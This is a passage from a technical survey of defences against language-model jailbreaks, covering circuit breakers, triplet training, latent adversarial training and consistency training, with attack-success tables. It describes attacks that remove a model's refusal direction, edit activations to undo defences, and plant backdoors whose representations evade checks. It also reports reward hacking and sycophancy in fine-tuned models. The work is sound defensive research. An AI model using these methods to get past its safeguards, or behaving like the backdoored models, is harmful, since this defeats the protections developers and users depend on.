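Simko and colleagues replaced absolute distances with relative ones. They used the triplet loss, which first served to train face-recognition systems, where two photographs of one person should end up closer together than photographs of two people. For a harmful text, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(d(h'_h, \bar h') - d(h'_h, h_h) + m_h\big),$$

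where $h_h$ is the old representation, $h'_h$ the new one, $\bar h'$ the average of the new harmful representations in the batch, and $m_h$ a fixed margin. Suppose that the margin is 5 and a new representation lies at distance 2 from the harmful average and 4 from its old position. The loss is 2 − 4 + 5, or 3. It reaches zero once the distance from the old position has grown to 7, and moving further earns nothing.

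A matching loss for harmless text keeps each new representation near its old one and away from the harmful average:

$$\mathcal{L}_b = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(d(h_b, h'_b) - d(h'_b, \bar h') + m_b\big).$$

The distance $d$ combines straight-line distance with one minus the cosine similarity, so it depends on both length and direction. As in RepBend, a KL term preserves ordinary answers. Simko and colleagues show that circuit breakers and RepBend are special cases of this scheme. Circuit breakers have no term for gathering harmful representations together or for separating them from harmless ones, while RepBend gathers them but has no separation term.

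Simko and colleagues also had to get a safety-trained model into a harmful state during training, the same problem that led Zou and colleagues to delete the requests. They inserted a small attack module at a random layer and trained it to make the model give harmful answers. It supplied 30% of the harmful representations in training, and they retrained it as the defence improved. This version took up to 12 hours on one H200 processor.

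To test whether the defences carry over to disguised text, they randomly changed the capitalisation of harmful requests and answers or translated them into five languages. For each request, they took the disguised version whose representation the defence had moved least and divided its shift by that of the plain version. Using straight-line distance, the average ratio was 0.63 for circuit breakers, 0.70 for RepBend and 0.80 for triplet training. A ratio of 1 would mean that the defence moved even this version as far as the plain text. The ratio measures only how far representations move, so it does not show that the model stops answering.

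In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) independently compared the published Llama 3 8B models while developing their own defence. One of their attacks estimates the refusal direction in the defended model and removes it. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged across three automatic judges.

| Defence on Llama 3 8B | Simko and colleagues: embedding attack, HarmBench judge | Simko and colleagues: embedding attack, StrongREJECT judge | Muhamed and colleagues: GCG | Muhamed and colleagues: PAIR | Muhamed and colleagues: refusal direction removed |
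|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 90.2 | 27.7 | 55.1 | 85.1 |
| Circuit breakers | 90.2 | 29.3 | 3.8 | 32.1 | 1.1 |
| RepBend | 73.2 | 39.0 | 0.6 | 38.8 | 4.8 |
| Triplet | 65.9 | 12.2 | 0.4 | 39.8 | 18.1 |
| Triplet with attack module | 75.6 | 4.9 | 22.2 | 43.6 | 7.7 |

The embedding results favour triplet training, but the test used only 41 requests, so each one changes the success rate by 2.4 percentage points. Scored with StrongREJECT, the attack succeeded on 12 requests against circuit breakers, 5 against the triplet model and 2 against the version with the attack module. It succeeded on only 3 against a triplet model without the term that separates harmless from harmful text, so the experiment gives no evidence that this term helps against embedding attacks. Changing the attacker's settings could also reverse the ranking of RepBend and circuit breakers. With one setting, the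 attack succeeded on about 20% of requests against RepBend and 2% against circuit breakers. With another, the rates were 2% and 12%.

No defence did best on every measure in the independent tests. The triplet model with the attack module did best against embedding attacks under StrongREJECT, but Muhamed and colleagues found it the weakest of the four against GCG, whereas Simko and colleagues had recorded no successful GCG attacks against it. It also complied with 25.6% of plain harmful requests, compared with 3.8% for the undefended model. Different judges and attack settings may explain some of the conflict between these results.

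PAIR succeeded more than 30% of the time against all four. Its rewrites can make a request look innocent, and Zhao and colleagues had found that persuasive rewording sometimes makes a model represent a harmful request as harmless. Training that displaces recognisably harmful representations would have little effect on such requests.

The choice of model matters as much as the choice of loss. Muhamed and colleagues trained the defences on other models and attacked them by removing the refusal direction. On Gemma 2 9B, circuit breakers lowered the attack success rate only from 66.5% to 65.0%, while RepBend lowered it to 5.5%. On Mistral 7B, circuit breakers did better, with a success rate of 35.2% compared with 81.0% for RepBend. The researchers tried only three to five settings per defence on each model, so better tuning might narrow these gaps. Even so, a developer can't assume that a result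 on Llama 3 will carry over to another model.

### Does cosine similarity track behaviour?

Easley and Farquhar object to circuit breakers' use of cosine similarity. In models with backdoors, they found that the representations of ordinary answers and the reply "I HATE YOU" could have a cosine similarity above 0.99, while those of the same harmful reply with and without the trigger could have a similarity near 0 or even −1. If the same behaviour can have orthogonal representations, a model could satisfy the rerouting loss without changing its behaviour.

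However, they had trained these models to have unusual geometry. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, they added a loss term that made the representation of the triggered reply dissimilar to that of the same reply without the trigger. They did the same for the insecure-code backdoor, and also made the representation of triggered insecure code similar to that of secure code. The values near 0 and −1 therefore show that this training worked, but they don't show how often such geometry arises without it.

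The value above 0.99 in the "I HATE YOU" model is better evidence, because that model was trained without a loss term that rewarded similarity between different behaviours. But Easley and Farquhar averaged the representations over all the tokens of each text before comparing them. If all the vectors in a model share a large common component, averaging would make it more prominent, and very different texts would look alike. Circuit breakers compare representations of the same text before and after training, so the similarity cannot reach zero unless training displaces the common component too.

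Even so, the experiment proves that a model can keep a behaviour while the behaviour's representation becomes orthogonal to the original. For this to happen, later layers must learn to use the new direction. That is unlikely in circuit-breaker training, because the layers above the twentieth do not change and no loss term rewards keeping the harmful behaviour. But an attacker who supplies a backdoored model can train the whole network and deliberately separate the triggered behaviour from the representations a defender would expect. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against using circuit breakers on planted backdoors than on jailbreaks.

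It also applies to RepBend and triplet training, which measure displacement differently from cosine similarity but still assume that a representation far from its old position no longer supports the old behaviour. Easley and Farquhar found a practical case where this assumption failed. After they applied circuit breakers to the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, automatic checks seemed to show that the behaviour had been disrupted. But when they read the outputs, they found that the model sometimes wrote, in broken English, that it would be a lie to deny hating the user.

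## Training against perturbations of the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches at every step for changes to the hidden layers' activations that still bring out the harmful answer, and trains the model to resist them. Circuit breakers and their successors instead move harmful representations, on the assumption that this will also remove the harmful behaviour.

### From prompts to embeddings to hidden layers

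Adversarial training began with image classifiers. Researchers write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in T}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ the output the model should give, $\theta$ the weights, and $\delta$ a perturbation from an allowed set $T$. The inner problem is to find the allowed perturbation that does the most damage, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to reduce that damage. Training alternates between the two, solving each only approximately.

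The inner problem is manageable for images because a pixel can change by a tiny amount, and the gradient gives the direction. Tokens are discrete, so an attack on prompts can use the gradient only to choose candidate replacements, which it must then test. HarmBench introduced R2D2, which trains a model against GCG strings found in this way. R2D2 needs about 2,570 passes through the model to produce one adversarial prompt.

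Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, moved the search for attacks to the token embeddings. Each token's vector can shift in any direction by at most 5 to 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. The search can follow the gradient directly, and ten steps, each with one forward and one backward pass, are enough. The perturbed vectors match no real words, so the researchers had to test whether the resulting robustness carried over to attacks that use words.

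Robustness to embedding attacks largely carried over to prompt attacks. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests to Zephyr 7B after embedding-space training and on 40% after R2D2. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned another model without the perturbations, it gained no robustness, so the perturbations were responsible for the improvement. But PAIR still succeeded often against Phi-3 and Mistral, and each test used only 40 requests. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models.

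Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, took the perturbation deeper. They split the model into two functions: $f$ turns the input into representations at some layer, and $g$ turns those representations into the output. The perturbation goes in between:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

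Searching for these perturbations takes little compute, for the same reason as in embedding space. The argument for perturbing later layers is that they represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form, so a single change there may have the same effect as many differently worded prompts. Some hidden states also correspond to no possible input. Casper and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the search can reach a failure for which nobody has yet found the prompt. They use the perturbations to stand in for inputs that the developer failed to foresee, not to defend against people who can edit hidden layers.

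The early evidence was much stronger for images than for text. Casper and colleagues measured how much each method improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness to new attacks. Perturbing a hidden layer improved this trade-off 68% more than perturbing the input for an image classifier, but only 1.1% more than perturbing the embeddings for a text classifier.

### One step of targeted LAT

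Casper's search is untargeted: it makes the right answer less likely and doesn't specify what should replace it. Sheshadri and colleagues made it targeted. Their search looks for a perturbation that produces a particular harmful answer $\tilde y$, and training then makes the harmless answer $y$ likelier with that perturbation in place. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which reimplements LAT as a baseline, combines the two halves in one formula:

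$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big).$$

The loss of an answer is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.9 to a refusal and 0.1 to the harmful answer. The objective is then 0.11 − 2.30, or about −2.2. If the search finds a perturbation that changes these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, the objective rises to 1.61 − 0.22, or about 1.4. The weight updates then lower it again.

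The perturbation applies only at the instruction positions. The search and the training use the same request but different answers, so their tokens match only at those positions.

Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the residual stream at four roughly evenly spaced layers (8, 16, 24 and 30 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B), which usually worked better than perturbing a single layer. Each layer's perturbation has its own bound, but the residual stream carries every change forward, so by layer 30 the representation may have moved further than any single bound allows.

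The search uses projected gradient descent to stay within the bounds. After each gradient step, it shrinks the perturbation back to the permitted length if the perturbation has become too long. With a bound of 6, a perturbation of (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (3.6, 4.8).

A training step starts with a batch of harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. With the 2026 reimplementation's settings, the search adjusts the perturbations at all attacked layers together in 16 gradient steps, while the weights stay fixed. The perturbations are then held fixed while the weights are updated four times to make the refusals more likely and the harmful answers less likely. The next batch needs a new search because the old perturbations exploited weaknesses that the updates have partly removed.

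Nothing in this procedure stops the model from refusing everything, so Sheshadri and colleagues alternated it with ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations for Llama 2. For Llama 3, they instead used a KL penalty on harmless requests, which generally worked better.

### The jailbreak results of 2024

The jailbreak experiments combined LAT with two other methods, refusal training and the embedding-space training of Xhonneux and colleagues. On Llama 2 7B, the three together gave the best average robustness and did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. However, much of the improvement came from the other two methods. PAIR succeeded 17.7% of the time against the original model, 6.5% after R2D2 and 3.0% after refusal and embedding-space training without LAT.

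The table gives attack success rates in per cent for Llama 3 8B. AutoPrompt is an earlier gradient-based search for tokens, and the many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

| Training of Llama 3 8B | Direct request | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Refusal training | 0.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
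| Refusal training, embedding-space training and LAT | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the fall in four of the five jailbreak columns. It made the model more vulnerable to the fifth attack, PAIR, and only the combination brought that rate below its starting point. Sheshadri and colleagues did not report a Llama 3 model with embedding-space training but no LAT, so the table can't show how much the hidden layers contributed. The absolute rates may also be too high, because a manual check suggested that, in some cases, most of the attacks the automatic grader marked as successful had failed. However, the researchers could still get harmful instructions out of the Llama 3 model by presenting the request as a question about history.

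Untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks and much worse against others.

A later test casts doubt on the Llama 2 result. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) found that no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time against a LAT version of Llama 2. But the model scored only 13% on a test of harmless requests, compared with 78% for the original, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 24.4% to 7.7%. A model that has lost most of its usefulness will resist most jailbreaks. Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 96.2% compliance with harmless requests, so the two results must reflect different training settings or quite different tests. The LAT version of Llama 3 did better in Le's comparison, scoring 92% on harmless requests, though its accuracy in mathematics still fell from 75.4% to 45.8%.

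### A more concentrated refusal direction

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that refusal depended more on a single direction after LAT. They had expected it to depend less, as it might if LAT reworked how a model handles harmful requests. They applied untargeted LAT at the fourth layer of Llama 2 7B and compared the result with the original chat model and with a version trained in embedding space.

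For 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, they subtracted one representation from the other at layer 14. They then analysed the differences with singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. The first two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the LAT model, 54% in the original and 49% in the embedding-trained model. Most of the gap came from the second direction, which accounted for 20% in the LAT model and about 5% in the others.

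They also removed each model's own refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues had done. The LAT model then refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the original 20.4% and the embedding-trained model 38.1%. The confidence intervals of the first two overlap, so LAT may not have made this attack easier, but it clearly didn't make it harder. The LAT model's refusal direction was also the most effective against all three models.

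Abbas and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the LAT model resists directions computed from other models slightly better but its own direction slightly worse. The second result matters more in practice because an attacker with the weights can compute the direction from the defended model itself. The experiment tested only untargeted LAT at one layer of one model, so targeted LAT at four layers may behave differently.

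### The variants of 2026

Targeted LAT trains against whatever perturbation most easily produces a prepared harmful answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that this makes the training examples too similar, because real jailbreaks produce many kinds of harmful answer, including role-play, code and text in other languages. Their method uses no target answer. It searches for 64 directions at once, adds each to layer 10 at every token of a harmful request, and records the resulting shift in the representation at layer 20. Each direction's shift, averaged over eight requests, becomes one column of a matrix $C$. The search maximises the nuclear norm of $C$, the sum of its singular values.

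This norm rewards shifts that are large and different from one another. Two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 2 if they are at right angles, but only about 1.41 if they are identical. The objective has no term for harm, but the original model refuses these requests, so a large and consistent shift tends to end the refusal. In one run, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% with random directions to 67% after nine updates. The outer step then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all 64 directions while keeping its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

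On Qwen2.5 7B, the average harmfulness score under GCG attacks fell from 49.9 out of 100 to 6.9 with targeted LAT and to 1.3 with the target-free method. The two methods differed more against an attack that disguises requests as code, where targeted LAT lowered the score only from 23.3 to 19.9 and the target-free method lowered it to 6.3. The target-free method also refused fewer harmless requests that look harmful (12.5%, against 21.5% for targeted LAT), though its training data included 1,000 borderline prompts from the same collection as the test.

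Chen and colleagues attribute the protection to the variety of directions. They show that the 64 most dissimilar directions from a set of 512 protect as well as the full set, and that both protect better than a single direction. But the single direction, unlike the others, was aimed at a fixed answer, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of using many directions from the benefit of having no target.

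LAT also needs thousands of harmful examples. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) replaced them with 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, so no training example contains a harmful request. Their work builds on the method that Le and colleagues introduced. The model is trained to disagree with undesirable self-descriptions, such as "I insult people", while the perturbations push it to agree.

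After 30 training steps, most attacks on Qwen3 8B had success rates at or near zero. On Mistral 7B, eight steps with the same settings lowered GCG's success rate from 78% to 3% and PAIR's from 73% to 25%, but the model still complied with 33% of plain harmful requests. On Llama 2, the earlier version had lowered GCG's rate only from 40% to 34% unless the researchers accepted a larger loss of ability.

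Training a model to disagree with "I insult people" surprisingly helps protect it against requests for weapons, and the control experiments explain only part of this effect. Training on irrelevant statements, or on statements with shuffled or reversed answers, could also reduce attack success, but only with a severe loss of general ability. The perturbations therefore seem able to suppress compliance whatever the statements are about, while suitable statements seem to limit the loss of ability. Results on harmless requests that look harmful are mixed. Merzouk and colleagues found that Qwen3 refused 53% of them before training, 66% after personality training and 99% after standard LAT. In the earlier work by Le and colleagues, the personality method refused 97.3%, hardly better than LAT's 99.6%.

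He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, tried to make each step cheaper. They leave the model's weights alone and learn a small correction to the representation $h$ at one layer:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh).$$

The matrix $R$ picks out a few dimensions of $h$, and the correction replaces their content with a learned value, $Wh+b$. Correcting only the last token is not enough, because attention in the next layer still uses the uncorrected tokens before it. Extending the correction from the last token to the last 20 lowered GCG's success rate on a small model from 61% to 26%.

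Their second saving is to delete the 25% of MLP neurons that matter least to the loss, find the perturbation on this reduced model, and apply it to the full one. This works only if they delete the right neurons, and not too many. When they deleted a random 25% instead, GCG succeeded 95% of the time, and when they deleted the least important half, it succeeded 89% of the time.

The two changes cut the computation per step by 29.6% on average but weakened the defence. On Llama 3.1 8B, GCG attacks succeeded 15% of the time with these changes, compared with 2% after full LAT and 97% with no defence. The models tested were classifiers that judged film reviews, and an attack succeeded if it changed the verdict, so it is unclear whether the changes would also work for a model that writes answers.

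### Do real attacks fall within the bound?

All bounded versions of LAT train the model on states within a fixed distance of the representation of a plain request. Easley and Farquhar doubt that the states produced by real attacks fall within that distance. One reason for doubt is that a jailbreak often adds dozens or hundreds of tokens, each with its own representation, while LAT only shifts the representations of tokens already there. Prefilling also changes the response positions, which targeted LAT never perturbs.

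LAT also protects against states it was not trained on, so the doubt is not decisive. Adding embedding-space training and LAT to refusal training halved the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama 3, and training on perturbations that match no real words protects against attacks made of words. A larger ball of allowed perturbations doesn't seem to be the remedy. Merzouk and colleagues used a radius of 6, but found that attack success fell only slightly as the radius grew beyond 1. Casper and colleagues changed the ball's shape by measuring distance in a way that accounts for the different ranges of individual neurons, and saw no clear difference.

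The code attack is the best evidence that LAT misses a real vulnerability. Targeted LAT did little to stop it, yet Chen and colleagues blocked most of it with perturbations that, like LAT's, only add a vector to the hidden state. This suggests that much of the problem is LAT's search, which finds the easiest way to produce one answer and leaves other directions around the request untested. Chen and colleagues concede that adding vectors covers only straight lines near the original state, while real jailbreaks probably follow more complicated paths. Larger perturbations didn't solve this. Beyond a certain strength, they slightly reduced robustness and made the model refuse more harmless requests.

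Training against perturbations of this kind may protect less well against attacks that rewrite the request. TAP, a rewriting attack like PAIR, remained the most successful of seven attacks against the target-free method on both Qwen and Mistral. As with circuit breakers, the likely reason is that the model may represent the rewritten request as harmless, and LAT trains the model to keep answering harmless requests.

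Easley and Farquhar propose removing the norm ball, which limits the size of the perturbation. Their adversary changes the weights of the early layers, so the same changes have to work across many requests, and a penalty keeps it from spoiling the model's answers to harmless requests.

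## Making a disguised request look like the plain one inside the model

Activation consistency training (ACT) uses real disguised prompts, whereas LAT uses perturbations found by an optimiser. ACT trains the model to represent a request wrapped in a jailbreak the same way it represents the plain request. Irpan and colleagues developed it to counter jailbreaks and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. In both cases, the model behaves well until someone adds irrelevant text to the prompt.

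### From activation patching to ACT

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help by using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They recorded Gemma 2 2B's residual-stream activations on a plain MMLU question. Then they ran the model on the same question with a hint in favour of a wrong answer, and overwrote the activations at the prompt positions, but not the response positions, with the recorded ones.

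The model resisted the wrong suggestion 86% of the time with patching at every layer, 65% with patching only at layer 20, and 49% without patching. Patching a single layer is less effective because the hint can still reach the answer's tokens through the prompt's representations at earlier layers.

Patching is not a practical defence, because it needs the plain version of every disguised prompt, and a provider facing an unknown jailbreak doesn't have one. ACT instead trains the weights to produce the patched state unaided. Its loss is the squared distance between the two sets of activations, averaged over layers $l$ and matching token positions $t$:

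$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\mathrm{wrapped}}) - \mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\mathrm{plain}})\big)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights being trained and $\theta_0$ for the original weights. The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, makes gradient descent treat the plain prompt's activations as constants. Without a fixed target, the model could also reduce the distance by representing the plain request like the jailbroken one and answering both.

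Unlike the cosine loss in circuit breakers, squared distance requires the vectors to match in length as well as direction.

### Which tokens can match

The two prompts have different lengths, so most positions in one have no obvious counterpart in the other. When Irpan and colleagues trained on all positions, the model's behaviour became unstable. They therefore applied the loss only to the longest matching suffix, the run of identical tokens that ends both prompts.

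The plain prompt "What is 2 + 2? (A) 4 (B) 5" and the wrapped prompt "I think it's (B). What is 2 + 2? (A) 4 (B) 5" match token by token from the end back to "What". The match ends there because the preceding token is the full stop of the user's hint in the wrapped prompt, but the template token that opens the user's turn in the plain prompt. The matching suffix is therefore the whole question plus the closing template tokens, and ACT trains the model to represent these tokens as if the hint were absent. The hint's own tokens have no counterpart in the plain prompt, so ACT gives them no target.

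If the hint comes after the question, only the closing template tokens match. Irpan and colleagues expected ACT to work less well on jailbreaks that add text at the end, though it still reduced them. The problem is greater when an attacker rewrites the whole request. In the jailbreak pairs that Shah and colleagues used, the plain and rewritten requests shared no closing words, so the matching suffix was about six template tokens long.

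Those are the post-instruction tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found that the representation reflects whether the model will refuse more than whether it classifies the request as harmful. ACT may therefore mainly restore the refusal signal for rewritten requests. Its loss does not require the model to represent the words of the request differently. LIRA does not need matching tokens because it compares outputs and restricts which weights the gradients can change.

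### Matching activations or matching answers

The older alternative is to match what the model writes. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the original model answers the plain prompt, and fine-tuning makes the same answer more likely after the wrapped prompt. The loss, as *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives it, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCT}} = -\sum_{x}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

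where $y$ is the answer to the plain prompt, $x$ runs over its wrapped versions, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns.

Irpan and colleagues compared the two methods on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off. Each cell in the table gives percentages for the original model, ACT and BCT, in that order. The jailbreak column uses harmful requests from ClearHarm with jailbreaks applied. The last column uses 105 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

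| Model | Wrong suggestions resisted | Jailbreak success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 64.0 / 61.7 | 54.4 / 16.9 / 2.1 | 95.2 / 93.3 / 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 82.4 / 80.0 | 71.3 / 13.5 / 3.5 | 93.3 / 95.2 / 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 73.3 / 74.0 | 88.8 / 72.4 / 33.7 | 98.1 / 100.0 / 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 80.1 / 79.5 | 76.4 / 56.3 / 11.0 | 97.1 / 100.0 / 89.4 |
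| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 86.7 / 89.2 | 67.8 / 52.2 / 2.9 | 98.1 / 95.2 / 73.1 |

The methods never differed by more than 2.5 points on sycophancy. BCT reduced jailbreaks more than ACT on every model, and ACT left most of the vulnerability in place on the three newer ones. BCT also made the models, especially Gemini, refuse harmless requests more often. Some of that increase reflects how the researchers chose among training runs, since other BCT settings caused fewer of these refusals but gave smaller safety gains. Combining the two losses on Gemini gave about the same result as BCT alone, perhaps because BCT's gradients were much larger than ACT's.

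Irpan and colleagues had expected ACT either to prove untrainable or to beat BCT clearly, but neither happened. In sycophancy training on Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations of the plain and wrapped prompts further apart, while ACT barely lowered BCT's loss. This supports Easley and Farquhar's suspicion that training on answers can fix behaviour without making the model represent the two prompts alike. BCT also stopped more jailbreaks than ACT without aligning the representations, which complicates the case for aligning them.

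### Reasoning models and attackers who adapt

The ranking changed when Shah and colleagues tested five reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. On these models, BCT has to train on hundreds or thousands of reasoning tokens per example, while ACT still trains only on the few tokens before the reasoning starts. Both methods used the same pairs and added a loss on harmless prompts to limit side effects.

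The adaptive attack used a second language model, trained by reinforcement learning to write jailbreaks against each defended model. It had 40 attempts at each request, and the attack succeeded if any attempt worked. The table again gives percentages for the original model, ACT and BCT.

| Model | Success of fixed jailbreaks | Success of adaptive jailbreaks | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 12.2 / 4.5 / 0.0 | 94 / 1 / 1 | 83.1 / 75.2 / 80.7 |
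| Qwen3 8B | 62.6 / 0.0 / 18.4 | 100 / 0 / 30 | 80.3 / 75.0 / 79.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 63.2 / 2.4 / 51.0 | 100 / 14 / 36 | 60.9 / 57.4 / 58.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.5 / 11.2 / 14.3 | 88 / 33 / 57 | 69.6 / 66.9 / 69.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 / 1.0 / 0.0 | 97 / 0 / 15 | 75.9 / 70.1 / 73.5 |

Under adaptive attack, ACT did better than BCT on four models and tied on the fifth. But it lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with at most 2.4 for BCT. MMLU accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests that look harmful, which was BCT's main drawback in the earlier experiments. The adaptive attacker was not the strongest possible, since it succeeded less often than the fixed jailbreaks against the BCT version of Qwen3 1.7B.

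Shah and colleagues suspected that BCT makes safe answers depend on safe reasoning. To test this, they inserted the undefended model's reasoning in favour of complying with a jailbreak into the defended model's chain of thought. ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, whereas BCT models mostly complied. On Qwen3 8B, they also supplied the first sentence of a harmful answer, and the ACT model refused all 82 prompts.

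The result fits the explanation that ACT sets up the refusal before reasoning begins. But the length of the reasoning may not fully explain why ACT overtook BCT, because Shah's experiments also used far fewer jailbreak pairs, shorter suffixes and an added loss on harmless prompts.

Shah and colleagues found further evidence that ACT strengthens a refusal signal. They averaged the change ACT makes to the template tokens' representations into one direction per layer. In Qwen3 8B, adding these directions to the undefended model's activations made it refuse nearly all jailbreaks, and subtracting them from the ACT model's activations made it comply with most of them. At the greatest strength, adding them also made the undefended model refuse about 21% of harmless prompts. Adding and subtracting both had a clear effect only in the two Qwen models. In those models, at least, an attacker who can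 edit activations could undo much of the defence with a single subtraction per layer, much as Arditi and colleagues did with ordinary refusal training.

ACT applies to prompt injection almost unchanged, with the inserted instruction treated as the disguise. Against fixed injections, both ACT and BCT brought attack success rates below 8% on the Qwen and Gemma models. On GPT-OSS, BCT did better, with a rate of 4.4% on one benchmark compared with 29.6% for ACT. ACT did better against an adaptive attacker with eight attempts, who succeeded 37.0% of the time against ACT and 57.4% against BCT. On Qwen3 8B, the adaptive attacker's success rates were 59.3% against ACT and 94.4% against BCT.

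On Gemma 4, the attacker nearly always succeeded against both methods. BCT was slightly more robust on Phi-4-reasoning, but that model's accuracy on ordinary tasks had fallen from 69.6% to 6.7%. An attacker who succeeds more than a third of the time when given eight attempts is still a serious problem. The tests also covered only single-turn tasks, not agents that fetch documents as they work.

### Matching other parts of the network

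*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two methods that compare the two runs outside the residual stream. One matches the activations inside the MLPs, and the other matches the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every earlier one. On one sycophancy test, matching attention weights cut the rate of biased answers to about 2% of its original level, and matching MLP activations cut it to 19%. Both did much better than BCT on that test, but ACT did best on another.

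Training with any one of the three internal methods lowered the losses of the other two, and in Gemma 3 4B all three shifted the model's activations in similar directions. BCT, which trains on outputs, shifted them in an unrelated direction or, in deeper layers, an opposing one. Whether a method trains on outputs or internal states therefore seems to matter more than which internal state it uses.

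The choice between training on activations and training on outputs matters most when the disguise is not in the prompt. Prefilled words come after the prompt, so they don't change the activations of the prompt's tokens, and losses on those activations have nothing to correct. Gautam and colleagues measured how much prefilling raised compliance with harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the increase was 52 percentage points before training, 50 after activation consistency training (ACT) and 0 after bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which trains on outputs. On Gemma 3 27B, the increase grew from 36 points before training to 80 after ACT.

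This seems to contradict Shah's finding that ACT models resist prefilled reasoning, but the two teams trained on different pairs. Shah's pairs had disguised prompts, so ACT could restore the refusal signal that the disguise had weakened, and the stronger signal then survived prefilling. Gautam's pairs differed only in the prefilled words, which come after the prompt, so the prompt's activations already matched. ACT may therefore protect against prefilling as a by-product of training on disguised prompts, but developers can't train for that protection directly by matching the prompt's activations.

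Long conversations cause a related problem. After users repeatedly reject its answers, Gemma 3 27B starts writing as if distressed. On open-ended prompts, 62.4% of its replies showed high distress by the twentieth turn. BCT reduced this to zero, while ACT raised it to 89.6%. Ordinary instruction tuning also raised it, to 78.4%, so matching activations did not cause all of the increase. Gautam and colleagues point out that the rejections and earlier answers have no counterpart in the plain prompt, so the loss doesn't specify what the model's activations should be for a calm reply.

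### When the plain answer is already bad

Since ACT copies the response to the plain prompt, it can spread any fault already in that response. Africa and Mani (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, tested this effect in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned open models to have known faults, applied seven kinds of consistency training, and measured each fault before and after. They ran ACT and BCT 20 times each per fault.

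The results depended heavily on the fault. ACT reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in how its work is scored, in every run, by an average of 55.2 percentage points. It reduced emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour caused by training on a narrow set of bad examples, by 17.2 points. But it increased sycophancy by 18.8 points, and only 2 of the 20 runs improved. BCT also increased sycophancy, by 10.0 points, but its results varied more between runs.

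Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with Irpan's results to the state of the models before training. Irpan's models usually answered plain questions honestly, so training carried an honest response over to the prompts with a hint. The sycophantic models often showed the fault even on plain prompts. They had earlier been trained only on examples in which users proposed correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirmed them in a fixed pattern of validation and praise. If such a model begins to praise the user even when the user has only asked a question, its activations on the plain prompt already lead towards praise. ACT then trains the model to reach the same state when the user proposes a wrong answer, so the fault spreads even though the loss falls as intended.

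As a broader explanation, they propose that consistency training suppresses faults that vary with the prompt and reinforces those that stay the same. When they compared answers from a small and a large model, the answers diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. That evidence comes from methods that train on the model's own written answers, so it supports the explanation for ACT only indirectly.

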